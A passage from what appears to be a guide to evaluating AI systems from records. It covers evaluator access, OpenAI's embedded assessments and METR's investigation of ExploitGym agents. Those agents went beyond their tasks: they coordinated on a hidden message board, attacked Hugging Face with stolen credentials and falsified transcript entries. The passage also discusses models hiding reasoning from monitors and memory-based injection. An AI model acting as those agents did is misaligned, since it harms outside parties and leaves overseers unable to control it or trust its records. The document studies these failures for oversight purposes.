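Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update or a model with low systemic risk, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step-change or a release decision that depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

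More access helps testers find hidden dangers, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms too, because evaluators with time and context can rerun a surprising test before they report it. Limited access can therefore make a system look more dangerous than it is, so testers should not assume that it always favours the developer.

Developers have some reason to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or inspect its filters learn things that would help an attacker if leaked, and those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards can probably manage these risks. Their argument rests largely on practice in other industries, so it is more convincing for document reviews than for new tools such as secure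 enclaves, which they concede are still burdensome.

A level is a useful summary, but a report should still list what the testers had under each of the three headings, because two teams at AL2 may have had different internals to look at and very different amounts of time. A level also doesn't show whether the testers used their access. If a team had white-box access but never looked at an activation, it left the internals untested.

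### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first arrangements, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, what they receive depends on the evaluation and may include source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training).

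Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. According to the announcements quoted in the newsletter thezvi, it will assess four claims: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, Apollo may see selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, and the behaviour those systems flagged. It may also talk to researchers for context.

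UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints and examine results from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, along with the rewards and any available reasoning. This access is hard to place on the AL scale because sending queries is black-box access, but the information about training goes far beyond the minimum and four months is far longer than twenty business days.

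Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo plans two public reports and promises that each will include "questions we couldn't assess". The promise matters most for the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because nobody can establish that from a selection of records. If OpenAI's monitors missed an attempt, it will not be among the flagged behaviours. Apollo might still find it in other records, but only for the models and dates it is allowed to examine. A careful report would limit the claim to those models and dates.

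Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can request more access during the review and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This would be a complete record of what was blocked if it also included dates and possible remedies.

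METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The scope of a broader assessment, covering the company's monitoring, has not yet been agreed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, so Goodfire's role looks more like specialist help than an audit.

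Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale objects to the "very narrow scopes" and says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another.

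Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each of them. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

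According to WXPR, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company adds that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list, and can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, describes the access as "deep" and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims.

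Both descriptions can be accurate, since access can be deep in a few places and absent elsewhere. But the critics have the better case on the promise itself. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious motive to belittle its own project.

The objection about Slack matters most when reporting what testers were blocked from testing, because they can record a refusal only if they knew what to ask for. Permission to request another interview doesn't help an assessor who has never heard of the employee or the incident. Von Arx values interviews because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. A list of declined requests therefore gives only a minimum for what the assessors did not see. They should also say how they found out what existed, and whether they relied mainly on documents and people that OpenAI had selected.

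### Evidence that disappears after the test

Redaction happens after testing, when the testers have already seen the evidence. They therefore don't change the status of the surface, but readers can no longer check it. The testers should mark where something is missing, explain why it was removed and say who asked for the removal. They can then read the redacted version as an outsider would. If a conclusion no longer follows from the remaining text, they have to narrow it or state that it rests on evidence they cannot show.

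A developer can intervene in a report without redacting it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. A right to approve the text goes further. In a note on independence at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR cannot prove with such a note that the approval changed nothing, but readers at least know to ask whether it did.

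In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research stated the limits of a later pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation had examined OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July and noted that OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. Their results therefore don't describe the system in use when the results were published. They also passed on OpenAI's statement (an attestation, in the terms used here) that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and warned that they had not verified the fixes.

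OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. This is worse for readers than visible redactions, because a summary that looks complete may be missing something important. CNA reports that METR and Redwood expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

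The November terms are better in this respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

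Apollo's rule for conversations with staff is stricter. It cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in June. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report the gap as a finding. If it doesn't find the gap but OpenAI attests to it, Apollo can publish the company's statement and say that it has not verified the statement. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information bearing on, say, the claim about internal use is missing, but not that it concerns a monitor.

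OpenAI's attestations here may be admissions, which are more believable than reassurances because a company seldom has a motive to confirm a damaging claim that isn't true. But a company also has a motive to confirm only the harmless part of what an employee said, so Apollo should state whether the attested wording covers everything the employee said.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, and explaining this restriction would not make up for the missing results. Its public report can cover only released models, even if Transluce sees the most worrying behaviour in an internal one. The board committee would know about that behaviour, but everyone else should read the public report as having no result, good or bad, for internal-only models.

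## What a transcript can and cannot show

If the travel company let the testers publish every transcript in full, readers could check much of the report themselves. They still could not tell from the transcripts whether the assistant's deletion tool removes anything from the database.

A transcript shows, in order, what the customer typed, what the model answered, which tool calls it wrote and what results the harness displayed. This is often enough for a finding. If the assistant prints a stranger's itinerary in the chat window, the transcript includes that itinerary. The testers need the booking database only to confirm that the itinerary is real, since a language model can make one up.

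A transcript shows the order of events only within its own run. If two runs can affect each other, for instance through a shared mailbox, the testers need clock times to know which event came first.

### Questions that need other evidence

| Open question | Example from the travel assistant | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did a displayed action take effect? | The tool returned "deleted" | Server or database logs; a snapshot (a saved copy) of the environment before and after the run |
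| Did anything happen on a channel that nobody recorded? | A nightly job rebooks a customer outside any conversation | Logs of network traffic and of every service the assistant can reach |
| What was there before the run began? | Stored memory holds a note from an earlier customer | A snapshot of memory, files and settings at the start |
| Is the set of transcripts complete? | The company hands over 60 transcripts without saying how many runs there were | Run counts from server logs or bills; interviews with whoever chose the transcripts; a second record to compare them with |
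| Did anyone or anything alter the transcripts? | A displayed result differs from the entry in the mail log | A copy stored where neither the model nor the people under review can change it |
| Why did the model act? | The assistant obeyed hidden text in a PDF | Reruns with one thing changed; measurements inside the model |
| What would it have done otherwise? | The customer might have objected to the new booking | Reruns in which the customer objects |

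Interviews mostly help explain the records. An engineer can explain how a colleague picked the transcripts or what an error code means, but can usually only guess why the model did something. Reruns are better for finding the cause, because testers can remove the hidden text from the PDF and see whether the behaviour goes away. Measurements inside the model can sometimes show that the network is using information that never appears in its output, but they require white-box access and people can misread them.

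### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

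Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

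The investigators also could not query the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". It ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers had no access to the internal model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model or examine its internals, and for the last two questions in the table they had little beyond what the agents had written. OpenAI's technical report mentions that the company keeps the model's checkpoints in restricted storage, so it could in principle lift this block and let somebody run the model again.

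### Why the first set of transcripts was too narrow

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, along with the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI later explained that it had compiled these transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the weaknesses the agents exploited.

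Searching transcripts for particular terms is a sensible way to find a break-in, but it works poorly for finding out who organised it or how many agents stayed out of it. For example, the search would miss an agent that handed out assignments without using any of the terms.

On its second visit, METR checked how much of the attack was missing from the transcripts that had been chosen to show it. It drew 100 messages from the board at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. It found only three of them in the 285 or so transcripts it had by then, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agent activity, which means most of the attack was missing.

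For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched all ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the message board's name and found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which events mattered, and an outsider can easily see that it would miss agents that never interacted with the board.

The wider set changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the second visit that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. Before that visit, they had offered to continue with the narrower set if they could describe its limits. A report based on the narrower set would have disclosed the gap but still missed the falsified entries.

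### Tracing messages back to transcripts

A set of transcripts contains little evidence of what is missing from it, so checking that it is complete requires a second record, which here was the message board. METR again drew 100 random messages other than files, all from 7 to 13 July, and had an AI agent search the 1,300 transcripts for the exact point where another agent had written each message.

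The search found the exact action for 93 of the 100. For six more it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script belonging to one, but not the action itself. That leaves one message without a source. The itemised counts in the methodology appendix differ slightly:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Agent and action found | 93 |
| Agent found, but the transcript ends before the message | 3 |
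| Agent found, but a reset of its working environment had wiped that stretch | 2 |
| Agent probably found, action missing for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Agent's script probably sent the message | 1 |
| No agent found | 1 |

These add up to 101, so one of the rows must be too high by one. The error doesn't affect the conclusions, but anyone who reuses the figures should know about it.

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity. The figures differ because the investigators had transcripts for nearly every agent, but many were incomplete. A separate estimate, which did not rely on tracing messages, put the loss from resets at 3 to 4%.

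If one message in a sample of 100 has no source, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of unsourced messages extends to about 5%, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than this sample alone can support. For the 93 exact matches, the interval is about 86% to 97%.

The check also covers only messages on the main board. Agents left messages in other parts of the software store and passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the store. METR found the estimate consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully. METR's scans suggest that communication outside the store was also a small minority, but they covered only agents that had used the board.

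### Effects, alterations and earlier events

The investigators' transcripts show agents writing commands and receiving results that look like access to Hugging Face's systems. The best evidence that the access was real came from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in, and that it had come across the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. More transcripts from OpenAI could not have replaced this evidence, because Hugging Face had collected it separately.

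OpenAI's report also describes agents putting a modified program into the software store under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had loaded it. A transcript could show the agents adding the program, but to learn whether it reached other runs, somebody had to check what those runs had loaded.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages on the board, but never saw them succeed. However, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines running the store by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

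Events before the runs are harder still to reconstruct. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and OpenAI says that it trained the internal model's agents during that period. In a July transcript an agent may appear to stumble on the idea of leaving a message, although the model could have picked up the habit in training. OpenAI wiped the store on 6 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. For the days between 26 June and 6 July, they had OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps. (Whether a behaviour depends on earlier conversation is easier to test, with a fresh session.)

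The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct some of the sequence of events. It looked for moments when an agent had checked the clock and estimated the times in between. When METR tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the typical error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times also tend to cluster, so the test covered the cases where the method works best. Despite such errors, the estimates can support a claim that hundreds of agents joined within a few hours, but they may not show which of two agents had an idea first.

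### A model as reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Three people cannot read that much in six days, so METR gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, agents searched every transcript, listed relevant entries and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote well over a thousand pages of conclusions. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but for some of the twelve searches they did not have time to absorb much of the write-up.

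The AI readers made mistakes that a careful person with enough time would probably have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a graph it drafted, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

Bias in one direction is more troubling than careless errors. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the step.

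GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR writes that it cannot rule out that the model lied or was deliberately misleading in its analysis, although METR noticed no specific instance.

The model's positive results here deserve more trust than its negative ones, because a person can check any entry it flags by opening the transcript. When it searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned ten hits, and the investigators judged only three to six of them real. They had no comparable way to check for cases it might have missed, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries. The statement "The search found no serious attempt to deceive humans" is therefore weaker than it sounds.

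Testers who rely on a model in this way can measure how much it misses by planting known examples in the transcripts and counting how many it finds, or by having a person read a random sample without seeing the model's summary. A second model from another company would be less likely to share the first one's biases. The report should also mark the conclusions that rest on AI reading alone. METR often does this. For example, it warns next to its count of the agents' motives that it had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. METR says it used AI readers because the investigation would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time available. That is a fair reason to use them, but it doesn't make the negative results any stronger.

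### Written reasoning as evidence

The investigators' transcripts included the agents' raw written reasoning. Outside readers see much less of it, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts in the published report and METR had to paraphrase the others.

This text can be very informative. Agents often wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." That makes it unlikely that the agent had simply misunderstood its instructions. It would probably not have admitted this in its final answer.

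A transcript records what a model wrote, and the model may be wrong about the world. The agents wrote at length about an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI's set-up had no such check. A written plan also doesn't show that the model acted on it. One agent wrote, after some hesitation, that it would keep a promise to risk its own task in an experiment for the group, but the investigators' notes don't establish whether it did. Agents that expressed ethical concerns rarely changed course, so those concerns were also a poor guide to their behavior.

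Motives are the hardest thing to establish from a transcript. METR had an AI label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Even if every label is right, the counts cover only the reasons the agents wrote down.

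A model may write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. OpenAI trained the internal model to be highly persistent, and this may have mattered more than any hope about the scorer. One could test the written reason by telling the agents exactly how the scorer works and running them again. If they still attacked Hugging Face, curiosity about the scorer would not explain the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this test while access to the model is restricted.

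Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is also hard to interpret. The investigators found little sign that agents meant to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. One reason to take this at face value is that the agents seemed unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that it may have to do with OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave things out. The reasoning is therefore better evidence when the developer has not done this, and testers should ask the developer and report the answer as an attestation.

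METR had met the same difficulty when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. It added that it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer bad signs, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A cleaner transcript could therefore come from a better model or from one that hides more. METR considers it impossible to tell which from an ordinary test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

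The reassurance also depends on somebody reacting to the signs, and OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack gives some reason to doubt that they will. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the agents' communication.

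### Objections to the investigation

Critics' main complaint is that OpenAI set the scope too narrowly. The seven questions left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The period covered was also short. The full report gives it as 26 June to 13 July, while *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary under the same title, gives 7 to 13 July. Virtually all the data came from that week, so the shorter period better describes what the investigators could examine. Agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and no outsider examined those break-ins as part of this investigation.

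Critics also object that the investigators used a model involved in the incident to read the evidence, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. OpenAI could also decline to invite the investigators next time. Some critics conclude that nobody should call the investigation independent.

METR answers part of this in a footnote. It acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew it might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the free credits and describes OpenAI as very forthcoming with answers and additional data.

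The history of the datasets supports METR on that last point, since OpenAI supplied the wider set of transcripts that revealed the falsified entries. It does not resolve the complaint about scope, because investigators can be right on all seven questions without addressing a more important eighth. Their report is good evidence of what agents did on the message board during one week in July, but it was never meant to show whether OpenAI's models behave like this in general.

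OpenAI published its own account on the same day, and METR had not seen it beforehand, so nobody had reconciled the two. METR reports that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board, whereas OpenAI says the agent found and posted 14 that day. METR may have counted only some of those the agent found, but neither report explains the difference. The reports also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes agents looking for models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, while METR thinks most wanted to understand the scorer. Most agents expressed both interests, so the labels fit either account, and only the ranking favours METR's.

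A third statement, which one critic attributes to OpenAI's report, is that no observed tampering affected the logs seen by graders or monitors. The critic claims that METR has disproved it. METR did find falsified entries in the transcripts it received. If graders and monitors relied on those same transcripts, METR's finding contradicts the statement. If they used a separate log, both could be true, and OpenAI would have to show which log it was.

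### Three grades of statement

Disagreements like these are easier to settle if a report makes clear how each statement relates to the record. For most purposes, it is enough to sort the statements into three grades.

A statement is *shown in the record* if someone with access to the transcript could point to the entry that shows it. One example is "The agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server", which assumes only that the transcript is genuine. If the writer replaced "wrote" with "knew", the statement would no longer be shown in the record.

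A statement is *inferred from the record* if it requires a further step, and the report should name that step. "About 700 agents took part in the attack" is an inference because it relies on an AI classifier to identify which agents took part. A careful version would be "An AI classifier, which we checked in part, identified about 700 agents that took part." The claim that the agents in the dataset were behind well over 95% of the board's activity is also inferred, from a sample of 100 messages. Inferences can be very well supported, and most of what readers want to know from an investigation will be inferred.

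A statement is *not determinable from the record* if reading more of the record would not settle it. For example, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know why. OpenAI's system logs might contain the answer.

Claims about what would have happened under other conditions usually belong in this grade too. OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Somebody could test part of this claim by running those guardrails on the recorded transcripts. But no transcript shows what the agents would have done after an alarm. OpenAI would have to run the model again to find out.

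Testers should state the grade together with the dataset, because the grade depends on which records they had. Before the third visit, the investigators were unsure whether each name on the message board belonged to a single agent. By the end they had 1,300 transcripts, so they could trace nearly every message to its writer and infer that each name usually belonged to one agent.

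## Testing whether a behaviour survives a fresh session

In the travel evaluation, the assistant disclosed another customer's itinerary in 4 of 60 chat-window runs. Suppose all four disclosures came after at least thirty messages. In one, the tester had said at the start that she was arranging a trip for colleagues. The assistant had saved a note about this in its memory, and an earlier run had left a draft group booking in the test account. Much later, she asked for the itinerary under a booking reference that wasn't hers, and the assistant printed it.

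The model may have relied on the conversation, in which it had already treated the tester as the group's organiser. It may have relied on the note, which the harness can add to the model's input without displaying it in the transcript. Or the booking tool may have returned the itinerary because the draft linked two accounts. Even a transcript that included the note and the draft would show only that they were present when the model disclosed the itinerary. To find out which one made the difference, the testers have to remove the conversation, the note and the draft one at a time.

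The company needs to know what causes the disclosure to choose a repair. If the conversation causes it, the company could repeat the privacy rule at intervals. If the note causes it, the company would have to change what the assistant stores. If the disclosure also happens with nothing carried over, any customer might trigger it with a first message. Testers should keep a finding even if it doesn't appear in a fresh session, because real customers have long conversations too.

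### One request under five conditions

The testers send the same request, often called a probe, under five conditions.

| Condition | Earlier conversation | Stored memory | Files and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued conversation | The live session, from just before the disclosure | On | As earlier runs left them |
| Replay | The same messages, copied from the transcript into a new run | Off | As earlier runs left them |
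| Fresh session, memory off | None | Off | As earlier runs left them |
| Fresh session, memory on | None | On, with the notes from the earlier conversation | As earlier runs left them |
| Fresh session, environment also reset | None | Off | Restored from a clean copy |

The most informative comparisons change only one column. The replay and the fresh session with memory off differ only in the conversation. Comparing fresh sessions with memory on and off isolates the effect of the stored notes. Resetting the environment as well isolates the effect of the files and accounts.

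The continued conversation differs from the replay in its memory and in anything else the live session contained that the transcript did not, such as hidden instructions. Most testers would probably first compare the continued conversation with a fresh session that has memory off. That comparison changes both the conversation history and the memory, so a difference in behaviour shows that something carried over matters, but not which thing.

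A replay that fails to reproduce a behaviour is weak evidence against it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that replayed runs may not repeat the original action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment. A behaviour may also depend on a combination of causes. If the assistant discloses something only when it has both the conversation and the note, neither the replay nor the fresh session with memory on will show the behaviour.

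To continue one conversation ten times from the same point, the testers need a saved copy of the session, which the company's engineers restore before each run. If the testers asked ten times in a row, each answer would become part of the conversation for the next request.

The probe also has to make sense on its own. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last user message in each of 180 conversations with the full conversation, with no earlier messages, and with a summary of at most 160 words. A second model judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do. Answers to the message alone differed that much from the full-conversation answers in 44.7% of cases, and answers written with the summary did so in 30.8%. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of these differences.

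If the travel tester's request was "show me hers as well", an assistant in a fresh session could only ask whose itinerary the tester meant. A careless tester would count that as good behaviour. The request "Show me the itinerary for booking 4471" works in all five conditions.

Testers can also remove just part of the conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared runs with and without the model's own earlier replies. Keeping those replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's task success from 89.6% to 68.8%, and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout showed a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. The study measured task success rather than safety, but the same method would work in the travel evaluation. If the disclosures stopped when the testers deleted the assistant's replies from the replay, the assistant had probably been building on its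 own earlier statements.

### Signs of an incomplete reset

Opening a new chat window does not guarantee a fresh session. According to an OpenAI help page for ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Remembered information can also remain in a memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps, and deletions may not take effect immediately. Testers who delete everything and start the next run a minute later may therefore still be testing a system that has access to the old information.

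The clearest sign of an incomplete reset is that the assistant repeats a detail it could only have learned in an earlier run. Testers can plant such a detail, for instance by telling the assistant that their cat is called Quillon and asking for the cat's name after the reset. A correct answer proves that something survived, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the reset worked, because the assistant may still have the name stored and not look it up. Comparing the memory and files with a clean copy before each run is safer.

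If the rate of a behaviour climbs over a series of supposedly fresh runs, that is another sign that each run may be leaving something behind for the next. Testers should also mix the order of the conditions, because otherwise whatever carries over will accumulate in the condition they run last.

Turning off an agent's memory does not delete the files it left on disk. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to pursue harmful goals. They found that even without a memory tool, these files led a later agent to act on the goal in 11% of runs.

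Testers cannot restore a public website from a clean copy, so they cannot always remove what earlier runs left there. During a UK AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, separate agents appeared to collaborate by reusing public material that others had left online, according to IT Brief UK. Testers can use new accounts, look for old material before each run, and state in the report what they could not reset.

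### Good behaviour that does not last

Testers who use only fresh sessions risk the opposite error, because a system may behave well at first and fail after long use. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three openly available models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for the answer, and a separate safety classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

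For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message from either side, which gave 2,048 paths through each conversation. They repeated this with ten random seeds. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request. Between 85% and 100% of the models' first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15% to 44%.

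The simulated user kept pressing throughout, so these figures reflect persistence as much as length, and a customer who has a long chat about hotels may see no such decline. Salmani and Lewis offer some evidence that the history itself matters. Over time the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. But they acknowledge that a message rated safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. One way to separate the two explanations is to send the late messages to the model with and without the earlier history. The study is a proof of concept with two requests and one classifier, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages.

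Drift can also be reversed. In an example from *Drift No More* (2025), a small Llama model began to exceed its word limit as conflicting instructions accumulated, and a reminder of the original rules immediately brought it back within the limit. A word limit is much less serious than a privacy rule, but testers can easily add a reminder to a continued conversation and see whether the disclosures stop.

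In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. The company paused access to the model until it had built new tests and safeguards.

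The travel testers can reduce this risk by sending a few probes after 5, 20 and 50 messages of ordinary conversation. If they don't have time, they should list long conversations as untested on a separate line of the coverage table.

### Memory carried over from earlier sessions

"Memory on" means little unless the report also states what the memory contained, because a session with an empty memory may behave exactly like one with memory off.

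*MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that an agent may store a harmful instruction from outside content as a rule and follow it in a later session, after the original content is gone. A tester who reads only the later transcript may find nothing in it that explains what the agent did.

Harmless memories can also make an agent less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that, in most of the harm categories it tested, attacks succeeded more often against agents with ordinary stored memories than against agents with none. Safety declined more in agents that stored detailed memories than in those that stored abstract ones. In the privacy category, the decline also depended on whether the memory contained explicit personal information. The travel testers should fill the assistant's memory with invented but realistic customer details, because a test that uses only hotel preferences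 might miss the problem.

Memory can also make a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and tested how readily models gave overly affirmative answers. Memory profiles of the users were associated with the largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic. A difference between memory on and off may therefore come from the extra text rather than from any particular note. Testers can check this by running another fresh session with notes of similar length on an unrelated subject in memory.

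### Summaries that replace the conversation

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original messages, and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summary may omit a rule that the user stated at the start, leaving the model without it.

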